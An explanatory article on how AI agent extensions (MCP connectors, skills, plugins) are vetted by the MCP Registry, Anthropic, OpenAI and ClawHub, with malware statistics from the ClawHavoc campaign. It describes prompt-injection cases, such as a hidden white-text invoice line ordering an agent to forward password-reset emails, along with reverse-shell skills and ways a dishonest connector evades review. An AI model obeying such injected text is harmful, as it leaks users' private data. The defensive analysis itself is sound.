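# Curated and open tool directories for AI agents, and testing unvetted tools before they reach real data

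## What does an agent hand over when it installs a connector, skill or plugin?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching files or sending email. The model itself can only produce text, so other programs turn some of that text into actions. Many of those programs come from third parties. An extension, in the broad sense, is any third-party add-on that an agent can use, and the common kinds are connectors, skills and plugins. AI companies list extensions in directories inside their products, open registries accept them from almost anyone, and users can also add one directly from a web address.

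How far to trust a stranger's extension with a real mailbox or a company's files depends first on what installing it gives away. At a minimum, installing it adds the developer's words to the text that the model reads. The user usually also grants access to an account, and some extensions run the developer's code on the user's computer.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to "summarise my unread invoices and email the total". The assistant reaches the mailbox through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP lets an AI application discover and call tools, which are single actions such as "search email", offered by a separate program called an MCP server. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*).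 Now each application and each server implements the protocol once.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, sets out a sequence that would run roughly like this for the invoices:

1. The application asks the email server for its list of tools. The server returns a name, a plain-language description and a list of expected inputs for each one, say `search_email` and `send_email`. The application gives these to the model along with the user's request.
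2. The model selects `search_email` and fills in the inputs: unread messages that contain the word "invoice".
3. The application sends that call to the server. The developer's code searches the mailbox and returns the text of six messages.
4. The application passes the six messages to the model, which adds up the amounts.
5. The model selects `send_email` and supplies the total, and the server sends the message.

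The agent reads the developer's text in the tool descriptions before it starts the task, and the developer's code runs at every call. The six messages also contain text from people neither the user nor the developer chose, since anyone who knows the address can send an email containing the word "invoice".

The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications always let a person refuse a tool call and show the inputs before sending them. Because these are recommendations, an application that emails the total without asking still complies with the standard.

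Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each server gets only the context it needs, and the full conversation stays with the AI application. How much context that is depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant conversation content and, if the memory feature is on, relevant memories. An email server also has to handle the mailbox to search it for the invoices, so the principle protects the chat much better than the mail.

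### Where the code runs

A connector is an MCP server linked to a user's account in an AI product. The server can be remote or local. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a remote server runs on the service's own infrastructure and the application reaches it over the web, while a local server typically runs on the user's machine.

A remote server cannot open files on the user's computer, but outsiders cannot inspect it to confirm what code it is running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, which sells security products. The study found that 67% of the MCP servers it tracked ran on machines under the publisher's control.

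Users can in principle inspect a local server, but it runs with their own privileges. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a start-up command that launches a package and, on the same line, uploads the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. A remote invoice connector that became malicious could misuse the mailbox, but a local one could also misuse the tax folder, the source code and anything else the user's programs can open.

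A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows using the access it already has. According to Agent Skills, the website of the open standard for skills, the agent reads only each skill's name and description at start-up. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions, then runs scripts or opens other files as instructed. An invoice skill might explain how to convert foreign currencies and include a script that extracts amounts from PDFs. The skill needs no separate sign-in because the agent is already signed in.

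*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which run locally with the user's privileges, with MCP, whose code runs on separately administered servers. The contrast holds only for remote servers, and only where skills do run with the user's privileges. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment without access to real files or accounts) on Anthropic's API, but with full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code has since gained optional isolation modes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a skill is dangerous without knowing which product will run it.

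A plugin is a package that can bundle skills and MCP connections so they install together. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes such packages, and Anthropic's version can also include commands, agents and "hooks", which run commands on the user's computer when certain events occur. Adding a plugin does not sign the user in to any service, so each bundled connector must be connected separately. The plugin's skills load whether or not its connectors are connected.

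Adding a plugin to Claude in a browser may also install a program on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude*, hooks do not run in the chat product, but a plugin added there is saved to the user's account and syncs to Claude Code, where it runs in full on the computer.

The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024 were more confined than today's plugins. They ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations listed in a typed manifest, and went through mandatory review. Li and colleagues judge later mechanisms against this standard and find that they fall short. They also report that few developers or users adopted the ChatGPT plugins, partly because writing one required programming skill and a manifest could not express a long procedure. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

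### What the user signs

A permission scope defines what a user allows a connector to read or change in an account, for example "read email" without "send email". Remote connectors commonly get this permission through OAuth, a sign-in method in which the user logs in at the service itself and approves a list of scopes, so the connector never receives the password. The service then issues the connector a token, which gives it access within those scopes until the token expires or the user revokes it.

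According to Anthropic, Claude can reach only what the user has permission to see on the outside service, so a connector cannot open a colleague's private folder. Within that limit, Claude requests the scopes that the connector advertises as required. If the connector advertises none, Claude requests the scopes that the connector's sign-in server publishes, which may be broader than the connector needs.

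The Model Context Protocol standard includes this fallback on the ground that a general-purpose application cannot know which scopes a particular service's tasks require, so the choice belongs on the consent page. Yet the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and warns that a stolen token with broad scopes gives access to data unrelated to the original task. The user must then narrow the grant, which is a lot to expect for a task as simple as looking up an invoice total.

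Applications also need a way to tell harmless calls from risky ones. MCP lets developers annotate their tools with hints, such as that a tool is read-only or that its changes are destructive. By default, a tool without annotations counts as capable of making destructive changes. But the developer supplies the annotations, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge in a blog post that a tool marked read-only can still delete files. The specification requires applications to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. According to the maintainers, most applications simply trust any server that has been installed.

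OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a mode in which ChatGPT treats tools with a read-only hint as read-only and all others as write actions, which the user must confirm by default. A developer who falsely marked a tool that deletes data as read-only would therefore avoid the confirmation.

### When an email gives the orders

Even a trustworthy email connector delivers strangers' text to the model. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the emails as one sequence, and cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry the user's authority. Prompt injection is text in a tool description, skill or document that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to language models' ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. Willison, a software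 developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query.

Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a skill than in ordinary data. A command to forward passwords looks out of place in an invoice, so a filter has some chance of noticing it. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so, as Li and colleagues stress, it has no boundary between instructions and data.

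*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 such attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models resist better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports figures from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and in 129 browser scenarios they never succeeded. But fake invoices cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker who mails them to thousands of people can accept a low success rate.

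The harm a successful injection can do depends on what else the agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The invoice task involves all three, although each would be fairly harmless alone. An agent that can only read the user's own archived invoices might add them up wrongly, but it reads no hostile text and can't send anything out. If it can only read strangers' messages in an otherwise empty mailbox, an injected instruction may fool it, but there is nothing to steal. An agent that can only send email will send what the user dictates.

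Now give one agent the full mailbox and both tools. An attacker sends a fake invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find recent password-reset messages and forward them. The agent opens the invoice because the user asked for unread invoices. It can search the rest of the mailbox, and it can mail out what it finds with the same tool that it needs for the total. (Theft requires the whole combination. Vandalism does not: an injected order to delete everything needs only hostile text and a tool that deletes.)

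A single email extension can supply the entire combination, but the parts can also come from several developers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code. They conclude that the risk depends on which tools are used together in a session, and that annotations on one tool cannot reveal it. Removing `send_email` from the invoice agent would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Willison points out that loading an image from the web or offering the user a link to click can also send data out.

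### Malice, mistakes and excess access

Some extensions are malicious by design. Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious skills in two public registries, including one named math-calculator. It is described as an arithmetic tool, but its script opens a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker control of the machine.

Honest developers can also cause harm by mistake. Suppose the invoice server files each batch of invoices under a number and returns the batch to anyone who supplies that number, without checking who they are. Another customer who guesses the number then gets the invoices. Model Context Protocol describes this attack and forbids servers from accepting such a number as proof of identity.

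An honest and correctly written extension can still have more access than the task needs. If a user only wants to see an invoice total, a connector with permission to send and delete makes any injection or stolen token more damaging than necessary. GitHub's official MCP server is a real case, or close to one. According to Willison, it could read both private code repositories and public issues, which an attacker can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that leaked the private data. An agent sorting public issues doesn't need access to private repositories. This could equally be called a design flaw in the server, and there is no clear distinction between such a flaw and excess access.

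An extension's exposure is how much harm it could do with the access it has, whatever its author's intent. A search for malicious code will not reveal exposure, because a connector with excessive permissions may contain no malicious code.

### How extensions arrive

A directory is a catalogue inside an AI product, whose operator decides what to list and how to label it. Anthropic's directory, for example, labels connectors Verified or Community depending on how thoroughly they were reviewed. A registry is an open list where publishers register extensions with little or no review of what they do. The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied mostly indexed skills by crawling public code repositories, so publishers did not have to register them.

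The remaining route bypasses catalogues. A user can add a remote MCP server to Claude as a custom connector by entering its web address, which Anthropic describes as connecting to an unverified service. On Anthropic's business plans, an owner first adds the connector for the organisation, and members then sign in with their own accounts. Users can also add plugins from a repository address or upload them as a file, and Anthropic's directory review does not cover plugins added in either way.

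A user can add the same server by any of these routes. Anthropic says that listing a connector does not change the tools it exposes, and that anyone with its address can add it as a custom connector. Once connected, a lightly screened Community connector's tools have the same access as any other connector's if the user grants them the same permissions.

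## How do directories and registries decide what to list?

A user who finds a connector in a catalogue, perhaps with a checkmark beside its name, may assume that somebody has made sure it is safe. What the operator actually checked varies a great deal. A listing can support up to four separate claims, which for an email connector that totals invoices would be:

- Identity: the company whose name it carries really did publish it.
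- Policy compliance: it follows the operator's rules, for example on how much conversation data it may collect.
- Working function: `search_email` finds the right emails.
- Security: it will not leak the mailbox, whether through malice or by mistake.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A large, well-known company can publish a server with a serious bug. A connector built to steal data probably searches email well, since nobody would keep using it otherwise.

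Four systems show the range of admission checks as of late 2026. The official MCP Registry checks little besides identity. Anthropic and OpenAI also check policy compliance and, for some listings, whether the tool works. ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, focuses on security but relies mostly on automated scanners.

### The official MCP Registry

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol launched its registry in September 2025, and it is still in preview. The registry lists servers but doesn't host them. Each entry contains a name, a short description, start-up instructions and a pointer to the software. The software is hosted either in a package registry (a public download site for code, such as npm or PyPI) or on the publisher's own machines.

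To add an entry, a publisher must prove control of the entry's name. The Model Context Protocol registry offers three ways to do this. The first is signing in through GitHub, the code-hosting site, which lets a user called alice publish servers whose names begin with `io.github.alice/`. The other two let the owner of example.com publish under `com.example`. The owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key either in the domain's DNS records, which are part of the internet's address system, or in a file at a fixed location on the domain's website. At login, the owner signs with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key.

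The registry also checks the package that each entry points to. A package on npm must contain the server's registry name, so a publisher cannot create an entry that claims somebody else's package.

These checks confirm that a publisher controls an account or domain, but they don't confirm the publisher's identity. Only owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name, because ordinary members who had that right could also overwrite its existing servers. But anyone who steals an organisation's publishing token can still overwrite every server the organisation has listed. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from a bank's will also pass the domain check, because the fraudster does control that domain. The maintainers can remove an entry that impersonates a real service, but only after someone notices it.

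The entry goes public without a security review. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work at all. They leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities, so the invoice server with guessable batch numbers would stay listed.

The maintainers have little capacity to enforce even these rules, and they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They usually remove a server by changing its status to "deleted", which leaves the entry readable through the registry's API.

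### Subregistries

This permissiveness is deliberate. The registry's designers want one complete list at the top and more selective lists, called subregistries, below it. Publishers register once, in the official registry. A subregistry's operator copies that list periodically, perhaps every hour, removes unwanted entries and adds information. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives user ratings, download counts and security scan results as examples. The designers intend AI applications to read the subregistries rather than the official registry, so under their plan users never see the unfiltered list.

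A subregistry can be a public marketplace attached to one AI product, or a company's private list of approved servers and its own internal ones. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* documents a working example that follows the common format.

GitHub runs a public curated list of MCP servers. According to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, a publisher lists the server in the official registry, then emails GitHub to ask to be included. Stacklok, which runs another curated list called the ToolHive registry, combines automated checks with manual review. It separates "Verified" servers from "Experimental" or "Community" ones, using thresholds that include the number of maintainers and the number of GitHub stars, which are a kind of bookmark. Anthropic also uses the labels "Verified" and "Community", but bases them on quite different checks, so neither label means much unless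 you know who assigned it.

The official registry leaves security scanning to the package registries above it, such as npm, and the subregistries below it. This plan is weak for remote servers, the more common kind in Ox Security's study, because they have no package for npm to scan. That leaves only the subregistries to check them, and their operators can test a remote server only from outside.

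Copies can also become outdated. Model Context Protocol recommends that subregistry operators keep each server's status up to date, but it does not require them to drop deleted servers. If an operator doesn't update a server's status, users of that subregistry could still find the server months after the official registry deleted it as malware.

### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic's Connectors Directory, the catalogue inside Claude, now has two tiers. In April 2026, Anthropic described a single review process for everyone and ruled out any preferred designation. By November, it was listing connectors by default after a light screening and selecting some for closer review.

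Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server. According to Anthropic, the process runs as follows:

1. The developer enters the server's web address. The submission portal reads the server's list of tools and flags any tool that lacks a title or an annotation.
2. The developer describes the connector, names a company and a contact, and declares whether the service behind it is the developer's own, a partner's or a third party's.
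3. The developer confirms having run every tool, and accepts seven policy statements on subjects such as prompt injection, financial transactions and the collection of conversation data.
4. Anthropic scans the submission automatically for policy compliance. By default, the connector then appears in the directory with the label Community. A person also reviews some submissions.
5. Anthropic may move a listing up to Verified review if it looks highly useful to Claude users. Anthropic assesses this automatically, and developers cannot apply. A reviewer asks for test access by email and runs a functional test of each tool.

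The written criteria are the same for both labels, and some concern security. Anthropic rejects a single tool that can both read and change data, such as a catch-all `api_request` tool, even if its description explains which uses are safe. This is because Claude's permission prompts depend on how a tool is marked, and no single marking would be accurate for a tool that does both. Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, but it always asks the user before running tools marked as destructive.

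Anthropic also rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden or encoded instructions, tell Claude to call software the user did not ask for, or tell it to fetch instructions on how to behave from elsewhere.

Other criteria have little to do with security, so a rejected connector may still be safe. Anthropic's (2026) directory policy excludes connectors that show advertising or exist to generate images and video, and it limits tool names to 64 characters. In April 2026, the most common problem with submissions was a missing tool annotation, which Anthropic blamed for 30% of rejections. The requirement is partly administrative, but annotations also determine whether Claude needs the user's approval before it acts.

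For a Community connector, Anthropic may have only the automated scan and the developer's assurances, whereas a reviewer has tried every tool in a Verified connector. Even so, Anthropic says that Verified "isn't a security audit". A reviewer who calls `search_email` can check whether the right emails come back, but would see the same result if the server also copied those emails to another machine.

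Anthropic picks connectors for Verified review by how useful they are, not by how much access they request. Reviewers therefore probably spend their time on the connectors most people use. But a rarely used connector with full access to a mailbox can remain Community indefinitely, while a popular one that looks up train times gets a thorough test. A Community label is weak evidence that something is wrong with a connector, because many may have too few users to be picked for review.

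MCP Apps are connectors with their own visual interface. Those listed in the directory can embed websites in Claude only if they have the Verified label. A connector that uses a different web address for each customer cannot be published without the label.

The directory does not list local servers or skills on their own, so developers have to bundle them in a plugin, which has a separate submission process. The remaining label, Custom, means that Anthropic has not reviewed the connector.

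### OpenAI's plugin directory

OpenAI's directory serves both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, publishers must first verify their identity, as an individual or a business, and the plugin then appears under the verified name. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, reviewers reject plugins from unverified publishers. Anthropic's submission steps ask for a company name and website but include no comparable identity check.

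The developer then uploads the plugin as a package. Automated checks cover its description and any skills it contains, and the developer can submit it for review only after the required skill scans finish successfully.

A plugin that connects to an MCP server needs more. The developer proves control of the server's domain by placing a string of characters, which OpenAI supplies, in a file at a fixed address on that domain or its parent. OpenAI then connects to the server and copies its tool names, descriptions, expected inputs and annotations into the draft. This stored copy is a snapshot, and it goes to the reviewers. (It also determines what users see when a tool later changes.)

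For these plugins the developer also prepares a test kit:

- a dedicated account filled with sample data, which reviewers can enter without a code sent by text message or email
- five positive test cases, each with a prompt, the tools it should trigger and the expected result
- three negative test cases, in which the plugin should refuse, ask for clarification or do something harmless
- a video that shows the plugin working

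OpenAI illustrates this with an invented notes plugin. In one positive case, the user asks for notes about a launch, and the plugin should call `search_notes` and return matching notes with links. In the negative cases, the user asks it to transfer $100, delete all notes, or show notes from a workspace the user cannot access.

The developer then accepts the policy statements and submits the plugin. OpenAI emails its decision, and the developer can appeal a rejection by replying. The developer chooses when to publish an approved plugin.

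OpenAI's list of common rejection reasons gives some idea of what reviewers check. Reviewers reject plugins they cannot log in to and plugins that fail their own test cases. They also compare the data that tools return with the developer's privacy policy, and may reject a plugin that returns personal data the policy does not mention.

Reviewers may also reject a plugin because an annotation does not match what a tool does. OpenAI interprets "read-only" strictly, so even a tool that writes logs does not qualify. If a developer falsely marked a tool that deletes data as read-only, a reviewer would have a chance to catch the error before the plugin was listed, but a user who connects the same server privately does not have the protection of that review.

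These tests are limited because the developer writes them. The eight cases show only that the plugin behaves as described in eight situations the developer chose, on an account the developer set up. A malicious server could recognise that account and behave well whenever the account is in use. OpenAI says it may also run automated scans or manual reviews, but does not commit to how thorough they will be.

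Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video, since they have no server to call. A skill can still misuse the agent's existing access, and OpenAI relies more heavily on the automated skill scan for these plugins.

Users can find a plugin that OpenAI has approved by searching for its name or following a direct link, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it based on usefulness and user satisfaction. Anthropic also makes a second selection after admission, and both companies use usefulness as the main criterion.

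OpenAI keeps plugins that contain hooks out of its directory. It tells developers whose plugins depend on hooks to distribute them for manual installation in the Codex desktop application. This keeps a risky feature out of the directory, but people who want such a plugin install it without the directory's review.

### ClawHub

ClawHub is open to almost any publisher. By the end of May 2026 it held more than 67,000 public skills, which would take human reviewers a long time to check. It runs every new release through scanners instead and publishes a security verdict.

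ClawHub's identity checks are light. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub confirms that the account may publish for the owner it names, and the first part of a plugin's name must match that owner. Publishers also cannot tag their own skills with words such as "verified", "official" or "trusted". ClawHub's *Skill Publish Guide*, a user-written skill, adds that publishers need a GitHub account at least a week old, which would slow spammers slightly.

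A new release is then "pending", and users cannot find it in search or install it while ClawHub checks the exact files the publisher uploaded. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes two outside scanners. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, checks a skill's instructions and declared capabilities for risks such as excessive permissions or data theft. A.I.G, from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, searches the instructions for known vulnerability patterns. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, uses their findings, along with the files, the requested permissions and the publisher's explanations, to produce a single verdict.

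A language model makes that judgement. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in its snapshot of the marketplace. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is affiliated with the marketplace, and NVIDIA, which makes one of its scanners.

ClawScan mainly checks whether the parts of a release are consistent with each other. An invoice skill that asks for mailbox access is consistent because it discloses the access and needs it for the task, but the math-calculator skill that opens a reverse shell is not. A skill's power alone doesn't decide whether it passes, which seems right because many useful skills have to run commands or handle passwords.

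ClawHub publishes the result on two scales. The audit status, which can be Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, indicates how users should react. The risk level, from low to high, describes how much power the release would have in normal use. A skill that posts articles to a user's website might show Review with medium risk even if nobody suspects its author of wrongdoing.

Of the labels in the four systems, the risk level comes closest to measuring an extension's exposure, but a high rating can also result from signs of malice.

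A Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. But ClawScan reads a skill without running it, according to a May audit page (ClawHub, 2026). ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary.

The third is that the set of scanners keeps changing. In February 2026 OpenClaw relied on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines and adds an analysis by a language model. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet". By May it was combining VirusTotal with SkillSpector and a simpler pattern search. In July the production set in OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) was SkillSpector and the pattern search, and the current audit documentation lists SkillSpector and A.I.G but no longer VirusTotal. Clean results from March and November therefore rest on different tests.

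A registry can also reject tools that its scanner cannot fully check. The version of A.I.G that ClawHub uses cannot read compiled Python files, so ClawHub currently rejects any skill that contains one.

After publication, ClawHub relies on user reports, repeated automated checks and staff. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide a listing or ban a publisher. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids disguised installation commands and undeclared requests for passwords, among other things. ClawHub asks users to report ordinary vulnerabilities in a third party's code to the publisher instead. The MCP Registry's maintainers also leave honest mistakes to the developers who made them.

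### The four systems side by side

| | MCP Registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | The holder of a GitHub account or domain | A paid account that names a company and a contact | A verified person or business; for MCP plugins, also the holder of the server's domain | The holder of an account with publishing rights |
| What is tested | Control of the name; match between entry and package | Community: automated policy scan. Verified: also a functional test of each tool | Automated scans; for MCP plugins, also eight test cases that the developer wrote | Instructions, files and permissions, which scanners read but do not run |
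| Who decides | Software admits; maintainers may remove later | Community: mostly software. Verified: reviewers, after automatic selection | OpenAI's review team | A language model; staff handle reports and disputes |
| What the label promises | The publisher controls the name | Community: light screening. Verified: tools tested and policy met at the time of review | The plugin passed OpenAI's review | Pass: no visible issue above low risk |
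| Can a user go round it? | Yes, by installing the package or entering the server's address | Yes, by adding a custom connector | Yes, through a custom MCP connection or manual installation | Yes, by copying the skill's folder |

The last row is the same for all four systems. They control what people can find, but people can still run tools that aren't listed. In *Capstone*, a lesson on a course site about skills, installation only requires copying a folder and restarting the agent. An attacker whom every directory has rejected can still post a web address in a forum with instructions for adding it. Some organisations prevent this by letting only administrators add connectors, but someone with a personal account usually has to rely on their own judgement.

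The table also shows that the strength of evidence varies across the four claims. OpenAI has the strongest evidence of identity, which is useful mostly after something goes wrong, because a verified business is easier to trace and harder to replace than a throwaway account. A verified identity is little evidence of whether the business writes good code.

Anthropic and OpenAI put the most effort into checking that listed tools work. The MCP Registry only promises to remove servers that are completely broken, and ClawHub's audit is not designed to test whether a skill does its job well.

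Directories with stricter admission don't necessarily make stronger security claims. ClawHub lets in almost anyone but publishes the most explicit security verdict, while Anthropic tests its Verified connectors by hand and declines to make a security claim about them. ClawHub's "Pass" reflects more automated work on whether a skill is dangerous, even though "Verified" sounds more reassuring. "Verified" reflects more human work on whether a connector functions, and neither label includes the other's checks.

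### A dishonest connector in each system

Suppose a developer builds an invoice connector that works well but also copies every invoice to a second machine, and the developer sells the contents. The connector runs as a remote server, and its tool descriptions are accurate except that they omit the copying.

The MCP Registry would list it, because the developer controls the domain. Anthropic's automated scan could well find no problems, and the connector would then appear as Community. If it became popular, a reviewer would call each tool and get the correct invoices back, and might then mark the connector Verified. At OpenAI the developer would have to verify an identity, which might deter some thieves. A developer who went ahead would probably pass all eight test cases. OpenAI's reviewers do look for undisclosed personal data in what a tool returns, but the copying happens on the developer's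 machines and leaves no trace in the response.

ClawHub might detect the copying, but only if the developer instead packaged the connector as a skill whose own script sent the copies. Its scanners could then analyze the script and flag that a tool for adding up invoices had no reason to send them to a second address. If the skill just told the agent to call the developer's remote server, the scanners would find only an ordinary request to an invoice service, and the copying would again go undetected.

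## How many extensions in open marketplaces are harmful?

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills in open marketplaces range from 0.16% to 17% or slightly more. Most come from companies that sell security products, and most describe one marketplace, ClawHub, in the same week of February 2026, when attackers were flooding it with fake skills.

### ClawHub from January to May 2026

The first malicious skill on ClawHub appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least one week old.

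Koi (2026), a security company, made the campaign public the next day. It had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

Nearly all of these skills used the same lure, a fake prerequisite. The skill's page looked professional and promised something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos. In the setup instructions, the attacker claimed that the skill needed a helper program and asked the user to download it or paste in an installation command. The helper was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. In an invoice skill, the fake prerequisite could be a "PDF component". Because the user downloads the malware separately, the skill's own files might contain almost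 no code, and none that is malicious.

Of the 341 skills, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities and 17 as Google Workspace integrations. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own installation tool, to catch people who mistyped it. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that even a very popular skill, called "Twitter", was harmful. Jason Meller, of the password-manager company 1Password, found that the download it required led to password-stealing malware.

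Other companies scanned ClawHub in the same days. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) covers just over 3,000 skills, hundreds of which showed malicious characteristics. Many of those were merely careless, with flaws such as passwords left in the code, but one account had published 314 skills, all of them malicious. *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, from the security vendor Bitdefender, reports that around 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February were malicious. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* counts almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20% of the total.

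By 3 February the OpenClaw project had removed many of the skills by hand. ClawHub also automatically hid any skill that three users had reported. Later that month OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill at publication. ClawHub would automatically approve skills judged benign, attach a warning to those judged suspicious, and block downloads of those judged malicious.

On 16 February Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. The actual share was probably lower, since the 824 seem to include skills that ClawHub had already taken down. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

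Scanning did not keep everything out. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's product, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that users could still download:

- Two skills from May used the fake-prerequisite lure to install password-stealing malware on Macs.
- One delivered the same malware as the February campaign.
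- One gave financial advice that always led through affiliate links, so that its publisher could earn commission.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a token, after the skill's operator had bought in at the lowest price.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so readers can't calculate what share were harmful.

### Why the estimates differ a hundredfold

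The lowest estimate comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Three more studies fall between theirs and Bitdefender's:

- Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. They work for Snyk, which sells security software.
- *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identified 49 as likely malicious.
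- Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills on two marketplaces. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, the company where three of the five researchers work.

| Study | Date of the data | Marketplace | Skills covered | What counted as harmful | How confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest and skillsmp | 98,380, all they could crawl | Intentional abuse | Sandbox runs of 4,287 suspicious skills, then manual review | 0.16% |
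| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Up to 3 February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984, including deleted skills | Malware, data theft and similar | Manual review of some of the skills a scanner flagged | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | "Likely malicious" | Audit against a standard list of AI security risks | 1.9% |
| Pandey and colleagues | July and August 2026 | skillsmp and ClawHub | 6,309 of middling popularity | Signs of malicious intent, including openly offensive tools | Scores from a language model; human review unfinished | 5.4% |
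| Koi | About 1 February 2026 | ClawHub | All 2,857 | Malicious skills | A researcher validated every finding | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | First week of February 2026 | ClawHub | Those it analysed that week | Malicious behaviour | The company's own analysis | About 17% |

The estimates differ partly because the samples came from different times and marketplaces. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, before the surge in malicious uploads, and from sites other than ClawHub. Bitdefender examined ClawHub at the height of that surge.

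But Koi and Snyk looked at the same marketplace within days of each other, and Koi's rate is six times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from how much checking each team finished. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's figure. Snyk's researchers did not have time to review all the flagged skills before they published, so their 1.9%, which counts the 76 skills they had confirmed, is a minimum. The 13.4% is closer to a maximum for what the scanner could detect, because it includes an unknown number of false alarms. The figure from Liu and colleagues is also a minimum, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that had raised no suspicion.

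The definition of a harmful skill affects the count even more. Liu and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues both covered skillsmp. The January study confirmed 136 malicious skills among the 73,193 there, or 0.19%. The summer study found some sign of a threat in 6.6% of its skillsmp sample, about 35 times the January rate. The marketplace may have got worse in half a year, and the samples differ, but the studies also used different criteria. The January study counted a skill only if it misbehaved in a sandbox and two human reviewers then judged it malicious, while the summer study counted any skill that a language model scored high enough.

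Counting every scanner warning gives the highest numbers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's own scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills. The researchers then compared 2,887 flagged skills from other sources with the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of the flagged skills, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub.

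### One campaign, hundreds of listings

Koi places 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found in one group, ClawHavoc, and the other six in three smaller groups. Without ClawHavoc, Koi would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues report, and they attribute 54.1% of their confirmed cases to a single actor.

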